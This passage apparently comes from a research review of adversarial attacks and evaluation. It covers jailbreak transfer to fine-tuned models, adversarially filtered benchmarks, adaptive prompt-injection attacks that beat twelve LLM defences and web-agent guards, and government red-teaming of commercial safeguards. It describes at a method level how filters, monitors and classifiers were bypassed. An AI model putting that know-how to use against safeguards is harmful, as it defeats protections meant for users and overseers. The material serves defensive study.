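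The experiments also favoured the attacker in some ways. Each model went through its fine-tuning data only once, so it probably stayed close to its base. As first published, PGP stops searching when a prompt works on both the base and the fine-tuned model, which requires some queries to the target. An attacker who had to choose one prompt in advance would probably do worse.

A revision from October 2026 reports higher rates for the Llama-2-7b descendants, from 66% to 78%, and tests models from 1.1 to 70 billion parameters. PGP succeeded against the 70-billion-parameter models 52% to 64% of the time. The researchers adapted these models with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition, and they acknowledge that full fine-tuning might give different results. LoRA resembles training only the top layers of an image classifier, because in both cases the attacker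 already has nearly all of the target's weights.

Adding examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data helped only a little. Up to 2,000 of them lowered PGP's success rate on one Llama-2-7b descendant from nearly 60%, but it stayed above 42%. The revised paper proposes another defence, in which the developer uses a secret key to alter the base model before fine-tuning it, so that the public version no longer matches the one being fine-tuned. Attackers who guessed keys at random, with ten tries per base model, had an average success rate of 29.9% with their best guess.

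### When attacks do not transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, found that images built to jailbreak one model mostly did not work on others. A vision-language model takes in both pictures and text, and usually consists of a vision backbone, a language model and a small connector that converts the backbone's output into a form the language model can use. The researchers used gradients to build images that make such a model comply with harmful requests, and tried them on more than 40 open models.

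The attacks always worked on the models they were built on, usually within 500 gradient steps. A single image could jailbreak eight models at once in about as many steps as it took to jailbreak one. The table shows the results on other models, as percentage scores from the language model Claude 3 Opus for how harmful and useful the replies were.

| How the attacked model differed from the target | Result on the target |
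|---|---|
| Separately built, sometimes with the same vision backbone or language model | Little or no transfer |
| Eight separately built models, attacked together | No transfer outside the eight |
| Same starting weights, but less training data | Score rose from about 15% to 40–60% (87.5% on the attacked model) |
| Same starting weights, but the target's connector had a separate first stage of training | No transfer |
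| Same model at an earlier point, after one pass through the data instead of three | About 40%, against about 30% with no attack |
| Eight close relatives of the target, attacked together | Nearly as high as on the attacked models, except for the two-stage target |

Attacks transferred less well as training continued, even between two versions of the same model. The language models in *One Leak Away* were fine-tuned for only one pass through their data. Longer fine-tuning might have protected them better, but *One Leak Away* did not test this.

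A shared vision backbone did not help here, although it was enough to fool image classifiers in the study by Arakelyan and colleagues. One likely reason is that any wrong label counts as a success against a classifier, so an attacker can distort the backbone's output in almost any direction. Jailbreaking a vision-language model requires a distortion that produces a detailed answer to a harmful request. The connector may also matter, since two models can share a backbone and a language model but translate between them differently.

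Schaeffer and colleagues contrast their results with those of Andy Zou's group, whose text prompts, built with GCG on open models, transferred to GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. Schaeffer's group also cites work by Meade and others that questions how well such prompts transfer. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that the success of text attacks can also depend heavily on which model the target descends from. Their GCG prompts, built on Llama-2-7b and Vicuna together, succeeded 40.2% of the time on descendants of Llama-2-7b and 0.8% of the time on descendants of Llama-3-8b.

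A failed transfer is weak evidence that the target is robust. In the formula from Demontis and colleagues, the target's loss may barely rise for either of two reasons. The target's gradient may be small, which is a real strength, or the surrogate's gradient may point in the wrong direction, which shows only that the surrogate was a poor one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that vision-language models that resisted transferred images were easy to jailbreak using the models' own gradients. They do not claim that transfer attacks on these models are impossible.

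Designers of defences have not always been as careful. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) notes that many researchers had used the attack by Papernot and colleagues to show that their defences held up in a black-box setting. But a defence might have survived only because the surrogate was poor. Arakelyan and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, which found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example would transfer to an unseen model.

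A failed transfer is most informative when the tester knows how close the surrogate was to the target. A tester who attacked the descendants of Llama-2-7b with PGP prompts built on Llama-3-8b would have measured a success rate of 0% to 3%, but an attacker who built the prompts on Llama-2-7b would have succeeded more than half the time.

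## Test sets built from a resource or against a particular model

An attacker looks for failures in one target, but researchers who compare many systems usually want one set of hard questions for all of them. They build it from resources too, such as a database of word meanings or the answers of an existing model, and their choice affects which systems do badly.

### One changed word

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, SNLI, has about 570,000 labelled sentence pairs, and the first sentence in each pair is a photo caption. By 2018, neural networks trained on SNLI labelled 85% to 88% of its test pairs correctly.

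Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, tested whether these networks knew what individual words meant. They built a new test set in four steps:

1. Take a sentence from SNLI's training data.
2. Replace one word. A synonym or a broader term should give entailment (sad, unhappy). An antonym or a different thing of the same kind should give contradiction (saxophone, electric guitar).
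3. Drop the new sentence if the replacement makes a two-word phrase that is rare in Wikipedia.
4. Have three paid workers judge each pair. Discard it if any of them finds the new sentence incorrect or ungrammatical, and otherwise label it by majority vote.

The replacement words came from websites for English learners and from WordNet, a database that records synonyms, antonyms and which things are kinds of other things. Every replacement word also appeared in SNLI's training data, so a network trained on SNLI could not fail merely because a word was new to it. People found the resulting 8,193 pairs easier than SNLI's ordinary test, with an estimated accuracy of 94.1% compared with 87.7%.

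| System | Ordinary SNLI test | One-word test |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 51.9% |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% |
| KIM (ESIM with WordNet) | 88.6% | 83.5% |
| Lookup in WordNet, with no training | not tested | 85.8% |

Chen, Ling and colleagues (2017) built KIM, described in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge*, before the new test existed. For each pair of words, KIM receives five numbers from WordNet. Three show whether the words are synonyms, antonyms or two things of the same kind. The other two show how far one word lies above or below the other in the hierarchy. For example, "dog" is one step below "canid", which gives a value of 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. KIM beat ESIM by less than one point on the ordinary test and by 18 points on the new one.

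ESIM's accuracy depended on how often a pair of words had appeared in contradictions in its SNLI training data. It was 40.2% for pairs that had never appeared in one, 70.6% for pairs with one to four such examples, and 98.5% for pairs with 100 or more. ESIM correctly classified 96.1% of the examples with swapped colours but 3.3% of those with swapped planets.

Decomposable Attention also had trouble with words that tend to appear in similar contexts, such as "Mexico" and "Peru". It represents words with ready-made lists of numbers that it never adjusts, and the lists for such words are often similar. Its accuracy on contradictions fell from 46.2% for the least similar word pairs in the analysis to 20.2% for the most similar.

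### Whether the test was circular

A test built from word relations favours a system that can look those relations up. The WordNet lookup predicts contradiction for antonyms and for things of the same kind, and entailment for synonyms and broader terms, which nearly reverses the procedure used to build the test.

Glockner and colleagues took only 706 pairs directly from WordNet's antonyms. The lookup got 94.5% of these right and KIM got 78.8%. Without these pairs, the lookup would score about 85.0% and KIM about 83.9%, so they hardly affect the result. People also decided the final labels.

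However, the other pairs depend on relations that WordNet also records. The lookup was right on all 613 country pairs and 98.7% of the colour pairs. The test therefore measures the one kind of knowledge that KIM's designers built into KIM. Because KIM is ESIM plus those word relations, the test is a good way to find out what ESIM lacked, but a poor way to decide which system is better at inference in general. Even with access to WordNet, KIM got 5% of the planet pairs right, while the lookup got all of them right.

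A bigger problem is that 7,164 of the 8,193 pairs are contradictions. A program that always answered "contradiction" would score 87.4%, more than either KIM or the lookup. Glockner and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and advise using the set only alongside the ordinary test.

The neural networks scored so far below 87.4% because they tended to label two sentences that shared all but one word as an entailment. Li, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference*, reran ESIM and found that it recognised 99.4% of the entailments but only 46.6% of the contradictions.

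### A limit that lasted about a year

BERT is a language model that Google pre-trained on large amounts of unlabelled text, partly by having it guess hidden words. Li and Sethy (2019), in *Knowledge Enhanced Attention for Robust Natural Language Inference*, trained it further on SNLI and tested it on the one-word pairs. Without WordNet it scored 91.1%, slightly above its 90.5% on the ordinary test. Adding a second inference dataset, MultiNLI, to the training raised the score to 93.2%. When they built WordNet's relations into BERT's attention mechanism, which determines how much each word influences the others, it scored 94.1%, the same as the human estimate.

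Without WordNet, BERT recognised 96% of the entailments and 91% of the contradictions, so it was not simply answering "contradiction" every time. It recognised only 11% of the neutral pairs, but there are just 47 of these and some of the labels are doubtful. Li and colleagues point out that changing "tomatoes" to "carrots" in one sentence counts as neutral, while changing it to "pumpkins" counts as a contradiction.

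They also tested whether models could handle entailment that runs in only one direction. A couple drinking champagne is drinking wine, but a couple drinking wine may not be drinking champagne. Only 32 of the 982 entailment pairs were one-way, and the rest were paraphrases. When the researchers swapped the two sentences in each of the 32, a model that handled the relation correctly should have stopped answering "entailment", so its accuracy against the old label should have fallen. BERT's fell by 97 percentage points and ESIM's by 25.

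The low scores of 2018 therefore showed a limit of networks that had to learn most word relations from SNLI's labelled pairs. Glockner and colleagues had correctly argued that labelled examples are an inefficient way to learn such relations, and BERT learned many of them from unlabelled text instead. Within about a year, it was clear that 65.6% was not a limit of neural networks in general.

A high score can mislead in the same way. Li and colleagues also ran BERT on the antonym questions from a different test set. BERT answered 56.1% correctly and KIM 49.1%. At least one of the two was right on 65.2% of the questions, so each answered some correctly that the other missed. BERT could relate "sun-lit" to "moon-lit", a pair missing from WordNet, while KIM was generally more accurate on pairs that WordNet contains.

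Low scores can also come from an unfamiliar question format. In *What Does My QA Model Know?*, Richardson and Sabharwal (2019) generated multiple-choice questions from WordNet and tested models already trained on other researchers' science questions. They then trained each model briefly on a few of the new questions, sometimes only 100, and checked that it still did well on its original task. If this training raises the score without hurting performance on the original task, the model probably already had the knowledge and only needed to learn the format.

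The best models did well even without practice, but their accuracy dropped by 8% to 15% when a question required two steps down WordNet's hierarchy instead of one. It dropped by 14% to 44% when the researchers gave credit for a concept only if the model could answer several questions about it.

### Questions chosen because a model failed

WordNet does not change with the model being tested. Other designers use a model as the resource, in one of two ways. In model-in-the-loop collection, which requires only query access, people write questions, see immediately how a model answers, and try to make it fail. In adversarial filtering, designers start with an existing test and remove the questions that are easy for a model. Researchers call the model the adversary in both methods.

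Adversarial NLI, from 2020, is the best-known model-in-the-loop set for natural language inference. Its writers tried to fool BERT in the first round and RoBERTa, a similar model, in the second and third. Before each later round, the designers retrained the model on the examples from earlier rounds.

A common filtering method, AFLite, works as follows:

1. Use the adversary to convert each example into a list of numbers.
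2. Train many simple classifiers on these lists, each on a different random part of the data.
3. Remove the examples that most of the classifiers label correctly when they have not trained on them.
4. Repeat until a round removes few examples.

Both methods can be unfair to the adversary. Suppose models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. Both are right on 700, only A is right on 100, only B on another 100, and both are wrong on the last 100. If a designer removes every question that A answers correctly, A scores 0% on the remaining 200 and B scores 50%. Removing the questions that B answers correctly reverses these scores, although the two models are equally accurate on the full set.

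Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how much the choice of adversary affects model rankings. They filtered four existing test sets with AFLite, using each of 18 models as the adversary, and ranked all 18 on each filtered version. They trained the filtering classifiers only on training data.

When a stronger model filtered the test set, the remaining questions were harder for nearly every model. On MultiNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% on the version that the strongest model had filtered. Guessing scores about 33%.

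The rankings also changed with the adversary. A model that came from the same pre-trained model as the adversary usually fell several places and never rose. The researchers had trained the two copies separately, but models with the same origin seem to make many of the same mistakes. These shared mistakes also help an attacker who builds jailbreaks on a target's base model.

Some of the reordering is probably noise. When every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few questions can move a model several places in the ranking. The filtered sets also contained more examples on which the original human labellers had disagreed. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

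Phang and colleagues found similar signs in Adversarial NLI. In the second and third rounds, most models did no better than guessing, but RoBERTa, the model the writers were trying to fool, did markedly worse. Guessing would get about a third of the questions right, so a lower score reflects how the writers chose the questions as well as what the model lacks. They had only a few such datasets to study and do not draw strong conclusions from them.

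### SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's widely used set of 4,326 short factual questions. For each question, the writer saw four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. Late in the process, the designers replaced one of the four models with the weaker GPT-3.5 to make some questions easier.

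GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the finished questions correctly, o1-preview 42.7% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%. Wei and colleagues used Claude's low score to check that the questions were not hard only for OpenAI's models. The check is reasonable but inconclusive, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 35% of the questions. It was right on 44.5% of the questions it attempted, compared with 38.0% for GPT-4o.

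Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the set to 1,000 questions. They removed errors and repetition, including most of 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. They attribute the repetition to poor incentives, since a writer who has found one subject the model gets wrong has little reason to look for another. Cleaning made the test easier, so they also favoured questions that three newer models (GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) had got wrong.

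They scored models by combining the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Of the 13 models, only GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored significantly lower on the new set than on the original, by 3.5 to 4.4 points. GPT-4o was one of the three filtering models, and the two Claude models are successors to another. This fits the pattern that Phang and colleagues found, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, the successor to the third filtering model, fell by only 1.4 points, which could be chance. The new set also differed from the original in other ways.

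The top scores on SimpleQA Verified in that study were 55.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 52.3 for GPT-5. Models with tools such as web search were nearly perfect. The low scores therefore measure what models remember, and are little indication of how often a model with a search engine would get such facts wrong.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) applied a stricter filter to harder questions. It collected 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts in subjects from mathematics to Biblical Hebrew. A question with an exact answer went forward only if the screening models failed to solve it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than guessing. The screening models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without images. About 13,000 questions from more than 70,000 attempts went on to human reviewers.

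| Model | Helped to screen the questions | First score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | No | 13.4% |

Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are "partially by design". The screening models score above zero because their answers vary from one try to the next. A model that answers a question correctly one time in ten will usually fail it during screening but may get it right later. The researchers warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

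The models used for screening did not score clearly lower than the others in the table. Grok 2 was not used in the screening and did about as badly as GPT-4o. The questions seem to have been hard for every model of the time.

Scores soon rose. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. *ReThinker* (2026) reports about 25.4% for Grok-4, a mid-2025 model, and much stronger models have come out since.

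### The case for choosing hard questions

Designers choose hard questions because a question that every model answers correctly can't show which model is better. When Phan and colleagues began their work, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, a popular test of academic knowledge, which left little room to measure further improvement.

Some ways of removing easy questions are also fair to the models involved. In the example of models A and B, if a designer removed only the 700 questions that both answer correctly, each model would score 100 out of 300, and they would still be tied. This kind of filter lowers every score but cannot change the order of those models, because it removes the same number of correct answers from each. The unfairness comes from removing questions that one model answers correctly and another does not.

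Phang and colleagues accept the case for harder tests. On the two of their four filtered sets that tested common sense, stronger models still tended to rank above weaker ones. They suggest filtering with several different models, which takes more computation, and comparing a wide range of models on the filtered set. They also advise against using the adversary's score to measure how hard a set is. For examples on which people disagree, they suggest collecting more human answers and testing whether a model can predict how those answers are divided.

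Even a fairly chosen set of hard questions gives a poor estimate of how often a model fails in ordinary use, since the designers left out most of what the model gets right. The questions also stay the same while models change, as do the lists of attack prompts that researchers try against new defences. Once the questions are public, a developer may train on them, deliberately or by accident. Phan and colleagues therefore kept a private set of questions to check whether a model had learned the public ones instead of the subject.

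## Tests designed around a known defence

Developers often test a language model's defence with attack prompts that worked on earlier models. This static test set shows how well the defence handles old attacks, but an attacker who is blocked will try something else. In an adaptive attack, the tester finds out how the defence works and changes the attack to get past it.

For example, the input (0.2, 0.3, 0, 0.4) fools the four-weight classifier at ε = 0.2. Suppose the developer adds a filter that rejects any input whose second number is above 0.25. The old attack now fails every time, so a static test would put the attack success rate at zero. A tester who knows the rule lowers the second number to 0.25 and keeps the rest. The new input passes the filter and scores −0.05, so the classifier still gets it wrong. The filter raises the smallest budget that works from 0.175 to only about 0.183.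 A stricter limit of 0.15 would raise it to about 0.217, which is a real gain, but the filter would also reject more harmless inputs.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* states the usual definition of an adaptive attack. The attacker builds it after the designers have completely specified the defence, and only the threat model limits what the attacker may do. If the designers then change the defence, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive and someone has to build a new one. The paper compares a final adaptive attack to a model's final test on data its developers kept out of training.

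Researchers also use "adaptive" more loosely, for any attack that changes in response to the target's answers, even if the attacker knows nothing about the defence. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) ran attacks of this kind on both models, using 7,826 harmful requests. The models stopped nearly all attacks that disguised the request in a fixed way, and most of the attacks that succeeded were ones that kept revising their prompts.

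Attackers who know the defence differ in how much effort they make. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), which tests a layered defence for language models that look up documents, distinguishes a defence that fails under heavy optimisation from one that fails because the attacker read its specification and left out a string. The second failure is more worrying because almost anyone could cause it.

### Thirteen image defences

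In 2017 hardly any designers of image defences tested them against adaptive attacks. By 2020 nearly all did, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). To find out whether the newer defences were therefore robust, the researchers chose thirteen from three leading conferences, covering a range of strategies, and bypassed every one. Most added no robustness at all. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

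Lack of knowledge can't explain the original results, because all thirteen defences claimed white-box robustness and their designers knew exactly how they worked. Many had reused an attack that someone else had written to break an earlier defence, without changing it to fit their own. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier papers contributed to this by publishing only the final, successful attack and not how anyone had arrived at it. They therefore described their whole process, which went roughly as follows:

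1. Read the paper and the source code, looking for reasons why the defence might still be vulnerable.
2. Work out which parts matter. Complicated defences often depend on only one or two components.
3. Write a loss that is high when the attack succeeds, covering as much of the defence as possible.
4. Choose a way to maximise it. If the gradients are poor, a method that uses only scores or labels may do better.
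5. Use each failure to revise the loss or the method, and try again.

The most interesting mistakes came in the third step, where some designers chose a loss that was a poor stand-in for success, so that even a perfect search would have returned an input the defence could handle. With the filtered classifier, for example, a tester who simply tries to lower the score ends up at (0.2, 0.3, 0, 0.4), which has the lowest score within the budget but which the filter rejects. The loss has to take the filter into account.

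For defences that try to detect altered pictures, the group often used a different goal. They took an ordinary picture from another class and changed the target's input until its values at one of the network's inner layers matched those of the ordinary picture. A detector that reads those values then has little to detect.

The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. But no single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The later CIFAR-10 entry MeanSparse supports this conclusion, because its apparent gain disappeared only when testers adapted their attack to it.

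### Twelve language-model defences

When researchers moved on to language models, many went back to static tests. Nasr and colleagues consider adaptive testing in that field worse than it was for images a decade earlier. Their own study covered 12 defences of four kinds:

- Prompting defences add instructions to the prompt or mark which text to trust.
- Training defences fine-tune the model on examples of attacks.
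- Filters use a separate model to block suspicious inputs or outputs.
- Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly can't anticipate.

Some of these target jailbreaks and others target prompt injection.

The group used four kinds of search. In each, the attacker repeatedly proposes inputs, scores the results and uses the promising ones to make the next proposals. The group ran the gradient search, GCG, against only one defence. In the reinforcement-learning search, an attacking model had five tries per session and 32 sessions per example, and training adjusted its weights towards whatever scored well. The model also received the methods section of each defence's paper. In the evolutionary search, a language model rewrote earlier attempts, eight at a time, and another model rated them from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries. The fourth search was an online competition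 with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

For each defence, the researchers chose the search they thought most likely to work. The table gives results for the evolutionary search on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent does tasks for a user and encounters planted text meant to divert it. The static attack is the fixed template that comes with AgentDojo. "Ordinary tasks completed" shows how useful the agent remained.

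| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Static attack (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search (GPT-5 Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks which text to trust) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
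| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden second run) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The other defences did no better. Static attacks reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, while the search succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which both rely on training the model. Data Sentinel checks whether the input distracts a model from repeating a secret key. Against it, the same attacker made the target do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

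The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, while the search succeeded against the same model 75% of the time. A researcher using only the static attack would have concluded that the model was already safe, and could not have measured any improvement from adding a defence.

The results for GPT-5 Mini also complicate the conclusion that the defences are useless. Spotlighting and PIGuard cut the search's success rate on it by about a third. The researchers expect that a larger query budget would close most of the gap. The results of single searches vary a lot, but a drop of 26 to 28 points across 80 test scenarios is probably not all chance. Agents using PIGuard also completed far fewer ordinary tasks.

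The study left out one promising family of defences, which make the agent settle its plan before it reads any outside material, so planted text can't change which actions it takes. The researchers skipped them because the attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios. They add that such defences suit only a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness. The study's success in breaking all 12 defences it tested is therefore strong evidence against defences that try to recognise or outweigh malicious text, but not against every design.

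### People against the search

The study compared people with the evolutionary search on 29 scenarios. In every scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. That comparison favours the people, because many of them attempted each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

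The share of submissions that succeed is a poor measure of a defence. With PromptGuard in place, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. The filter is very unlikely to have helped attackers that much, so the two challenges probably drew different mixtures of skilled people, beginners and people resubmitting the same text.

Automated searches may fail partly because they stop exploring. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacking model, rewarding it only for success. After 12 updates against an unchanging target, its attacks on a given request were only about half as varied as before training. When the target was also learning, the attacks kept 89% of their variety, though they narrowed later. Attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often, so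 training favoured them. Tava ran each setting once, with small models, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Still, thousands of failed attempts by a trained attacker may all be versions of a few ideas.

### How much of the success comes from knowledge

In the study by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attacks succeeded more often than static ones for several reasons. The static attack was a single template, while the adaptive search had hundreds of queries, feedback after each one and a strong language model to write its attempts. Knowledge of the defence was only one of the differences, and the human participants didn't have it, since nobody told them which defences they might face.

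Their tests of MELON come closest to isolating the effect of the attacker's knowledge. MELON runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a harmless instruction to summarise the material the agent has read. If the agent tries the same action both times, MELON flags it, because the action probably came from the material and not from the user.

With Llama-3.3-70B as the underlying model, the static attack succeeded 23% of the time. The search reached 76% without information about MELON, because some of its attempts happened to trigger the harmful action only in the first run. When the researchers gave the search full access to MELON's paper and implementation, it quickly found a method for doing this, and its success rate rose to 95%.

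Knowing the defence cut the attacker's failure rate from 24% to 5%, but most of the improvement over the static attack came from searching with feedback. The comparison covers one defence on one model. Knowing the defence would probably matter more to an attacker with too few queries to find the trick by accident.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, studied AI agents that click and type on websites. The attacker controls a pop-up that looks ordinary but leads the agent to a harmful page or download. One attacker didn't know the defence and used a fixed pop-up. A second received a description of the defence, but not its weights, and could rewrite the pop-up for up to ten rounds, with feedback after each. Some agents saw only screenshots, and others could also read a list of the page's buttons and fields.

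| Defence | Type of agent | Fixed pop-up | Adapted pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard (checks the screenshot) | Screenshot and page elements | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard | Screenshot only | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction (checks each action against the user's task) | Screenshot and page elements | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| DeAction | Screenshot only | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense (shows the agent examples of caution) | Screenshot only | 36.9% | 69.8% |

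Every other defence had already failed at least 87% of the time against the fixed pop-up, so adapting the attack could add little. SnapGuard's performance fell the most. Nearly all its alarms had come from a single check on how complex the page looked, and attackers can easily adapt to a defence that depends on one simple signal. Here too, the informed attacker differed from the uninformed one in both knowledge and feedback, so the results can't separate the effects of the two.

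Zhang and colleagues then retrained one detector on their attack pages. The attack success rate fell to 0%, but the detector now raised false alarms on 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 76.7% for the other, up from 1.1%. The 0% was also measured against attacks that the detector had learned from. By the definition in *Obfuscated Gradients*, the retrained detector is a new defence, so measuring its strength would take a new adaptive attack. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) proposes defences that keep learning from the attacks they meet. Such a defence has no final specification, so a tester can't wait for one.

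Knowing about the defence made a smaller but clear difference in a test of privacy. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) examines membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether particular data was used in training. It scores attacks on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Against a defence that removes revealing tokens, an attacker unaware of the removal scored 0.548, while attackers who knew about it and measured something else scored 0.653 and 0.694.

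### What government testers received

Commercial developers don't publish their safeguards in enough detail for an outsider to design attacks around them, but some give government testers the missing information. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both published in September 2025, describe what the companies shared with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

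| Resource | Anthropic, to AISI and CAISI | OpenAI, to AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected | Versions with some guardrails removed |
| Safeguards | Prototypes before release | Prototypes that OpenAI had not made public |
| Documents | Safeguard designs, known weaknesses, detailed content rules | Internal rules on biological misuse |
| Feedback during tests | Classifier scores | The written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations |
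| Enforcement | Not described | Account bans switched off, and some safeguards on request |

Testers with access to an unprotected model can first develop an attack on it and then refine the attack to get past each safeguard. They can also see what a full harmful answer looks like, which helps them judge whether a jailbreak has produced one or only something vaguely similar.

The Anthropic tests covered the company's constitutional classifiers, separate models meant to detect jailbreaks. The testers found that hidden instructions could mislead early versions, and that several ways of disguising or splitting up harmful text escaped detection. They also found universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests. One of these led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing only that vulnerability.

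AISI's tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards began in May 2025, continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and produced more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by fixing product settings that had let harmful content pass without moderation, changing how it enforced its rules and retraining some classifiers. AISI then attacked each strengthened version, which meets a definition of adaptive testing that requires tests against the latest defence.

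CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent, which can use a computer on a user's behalf, to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released product. CAISI found two security flaws that at first seemed harmless because other protections blocked their use. It combined them with an attack on the agent itself, and could then take over the computer session about half the time and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problems within one business day.

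Both companies were describing their own products, and neither published the full test reports, but the testers' accounts broadly agree with theirs. The AI Security Institute says it found dozens of vulnerabilities in its biological tests with the two companies, including new universal jailbreaks.

### Whether the access is realistic

OpenAI noted that real attackers would have neither the monitor's reasoning nor the details of the safeguard design, and would be subject to bans. By the end of the tests, AISI needed sophisticated methods to find a universal jailbreak, and its attempts set off many moderation flags. OpenAI concluded that it would probably detect a malicious user doing the same work and eventually ban the account.

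One reply is that the testers' access mostly saves time. Anthropic said that its documents helped testers focus on promising areas instead of "searching blindly", and that scores helped them refine their attacks. A patient attacker could learn some of the same things by trial and error, as did the search that beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about what the defence was. Test periods are also short, while a deployed system may face attackers for months.

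Designs also leak, which is why designers who follow Kerckhoffs's principle don't depend on keeping them secret. Staff change jobs, companies publish papers, and someone who finds out how a filter works can tell others.

These replies apply to some resources better than others. A design leak can't be undone, so it is sensible to test as though attackers have the design. But to see a monitor's reasoning live, an attacker would need continuing access to the company's systems. Bans are part of the defence, not information about it, so a test that switches them off measures only the remaining safeguards.

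Bans don't remove the threat either, because attackers can spread their attempts over many accounts or develop most of the attack elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues developed pop-ups against agents built on one open model, then tried them on agents built on two others with the same defences. With no further queries, the pop-ups succeeded between 83.9% and 94.7% of the time on average. They transferred because the attacker could practise against a copy of the defence. An attacker facing a company's private safeguards has no such copy unless somebody leaks it.

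A developer needs both a test with full access and an estimate of the time, flagged queries and accounts an outsider would need to break the system. The test shows whether a weakness exists, and soon enough for the developer to fix it. The estimate shows how many people could exploit the weakness today, but it is a poor guide to the future, since a universal jailbreak may take an expert days to discover and a stranger a minute to copy. With the test alone, the developer can't distinguish a system that anyone can break in ten minutes from one that only a well-equipped team can break in a week.

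### Reports that try to give both

AISI has mostly measured the difficulty of breaking a system in hours of expert work. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads AISI's red team (the people who simulate attacks), reported that the team had broken every system it tested. Breaking safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for some other kinds of harmful content. Over six months, the time needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours. More capable models were hardly any harder to jailbreak, and Davies credits the improvement to work on safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the team had got the newest ChatGPT to give hacking tips in about six hours.

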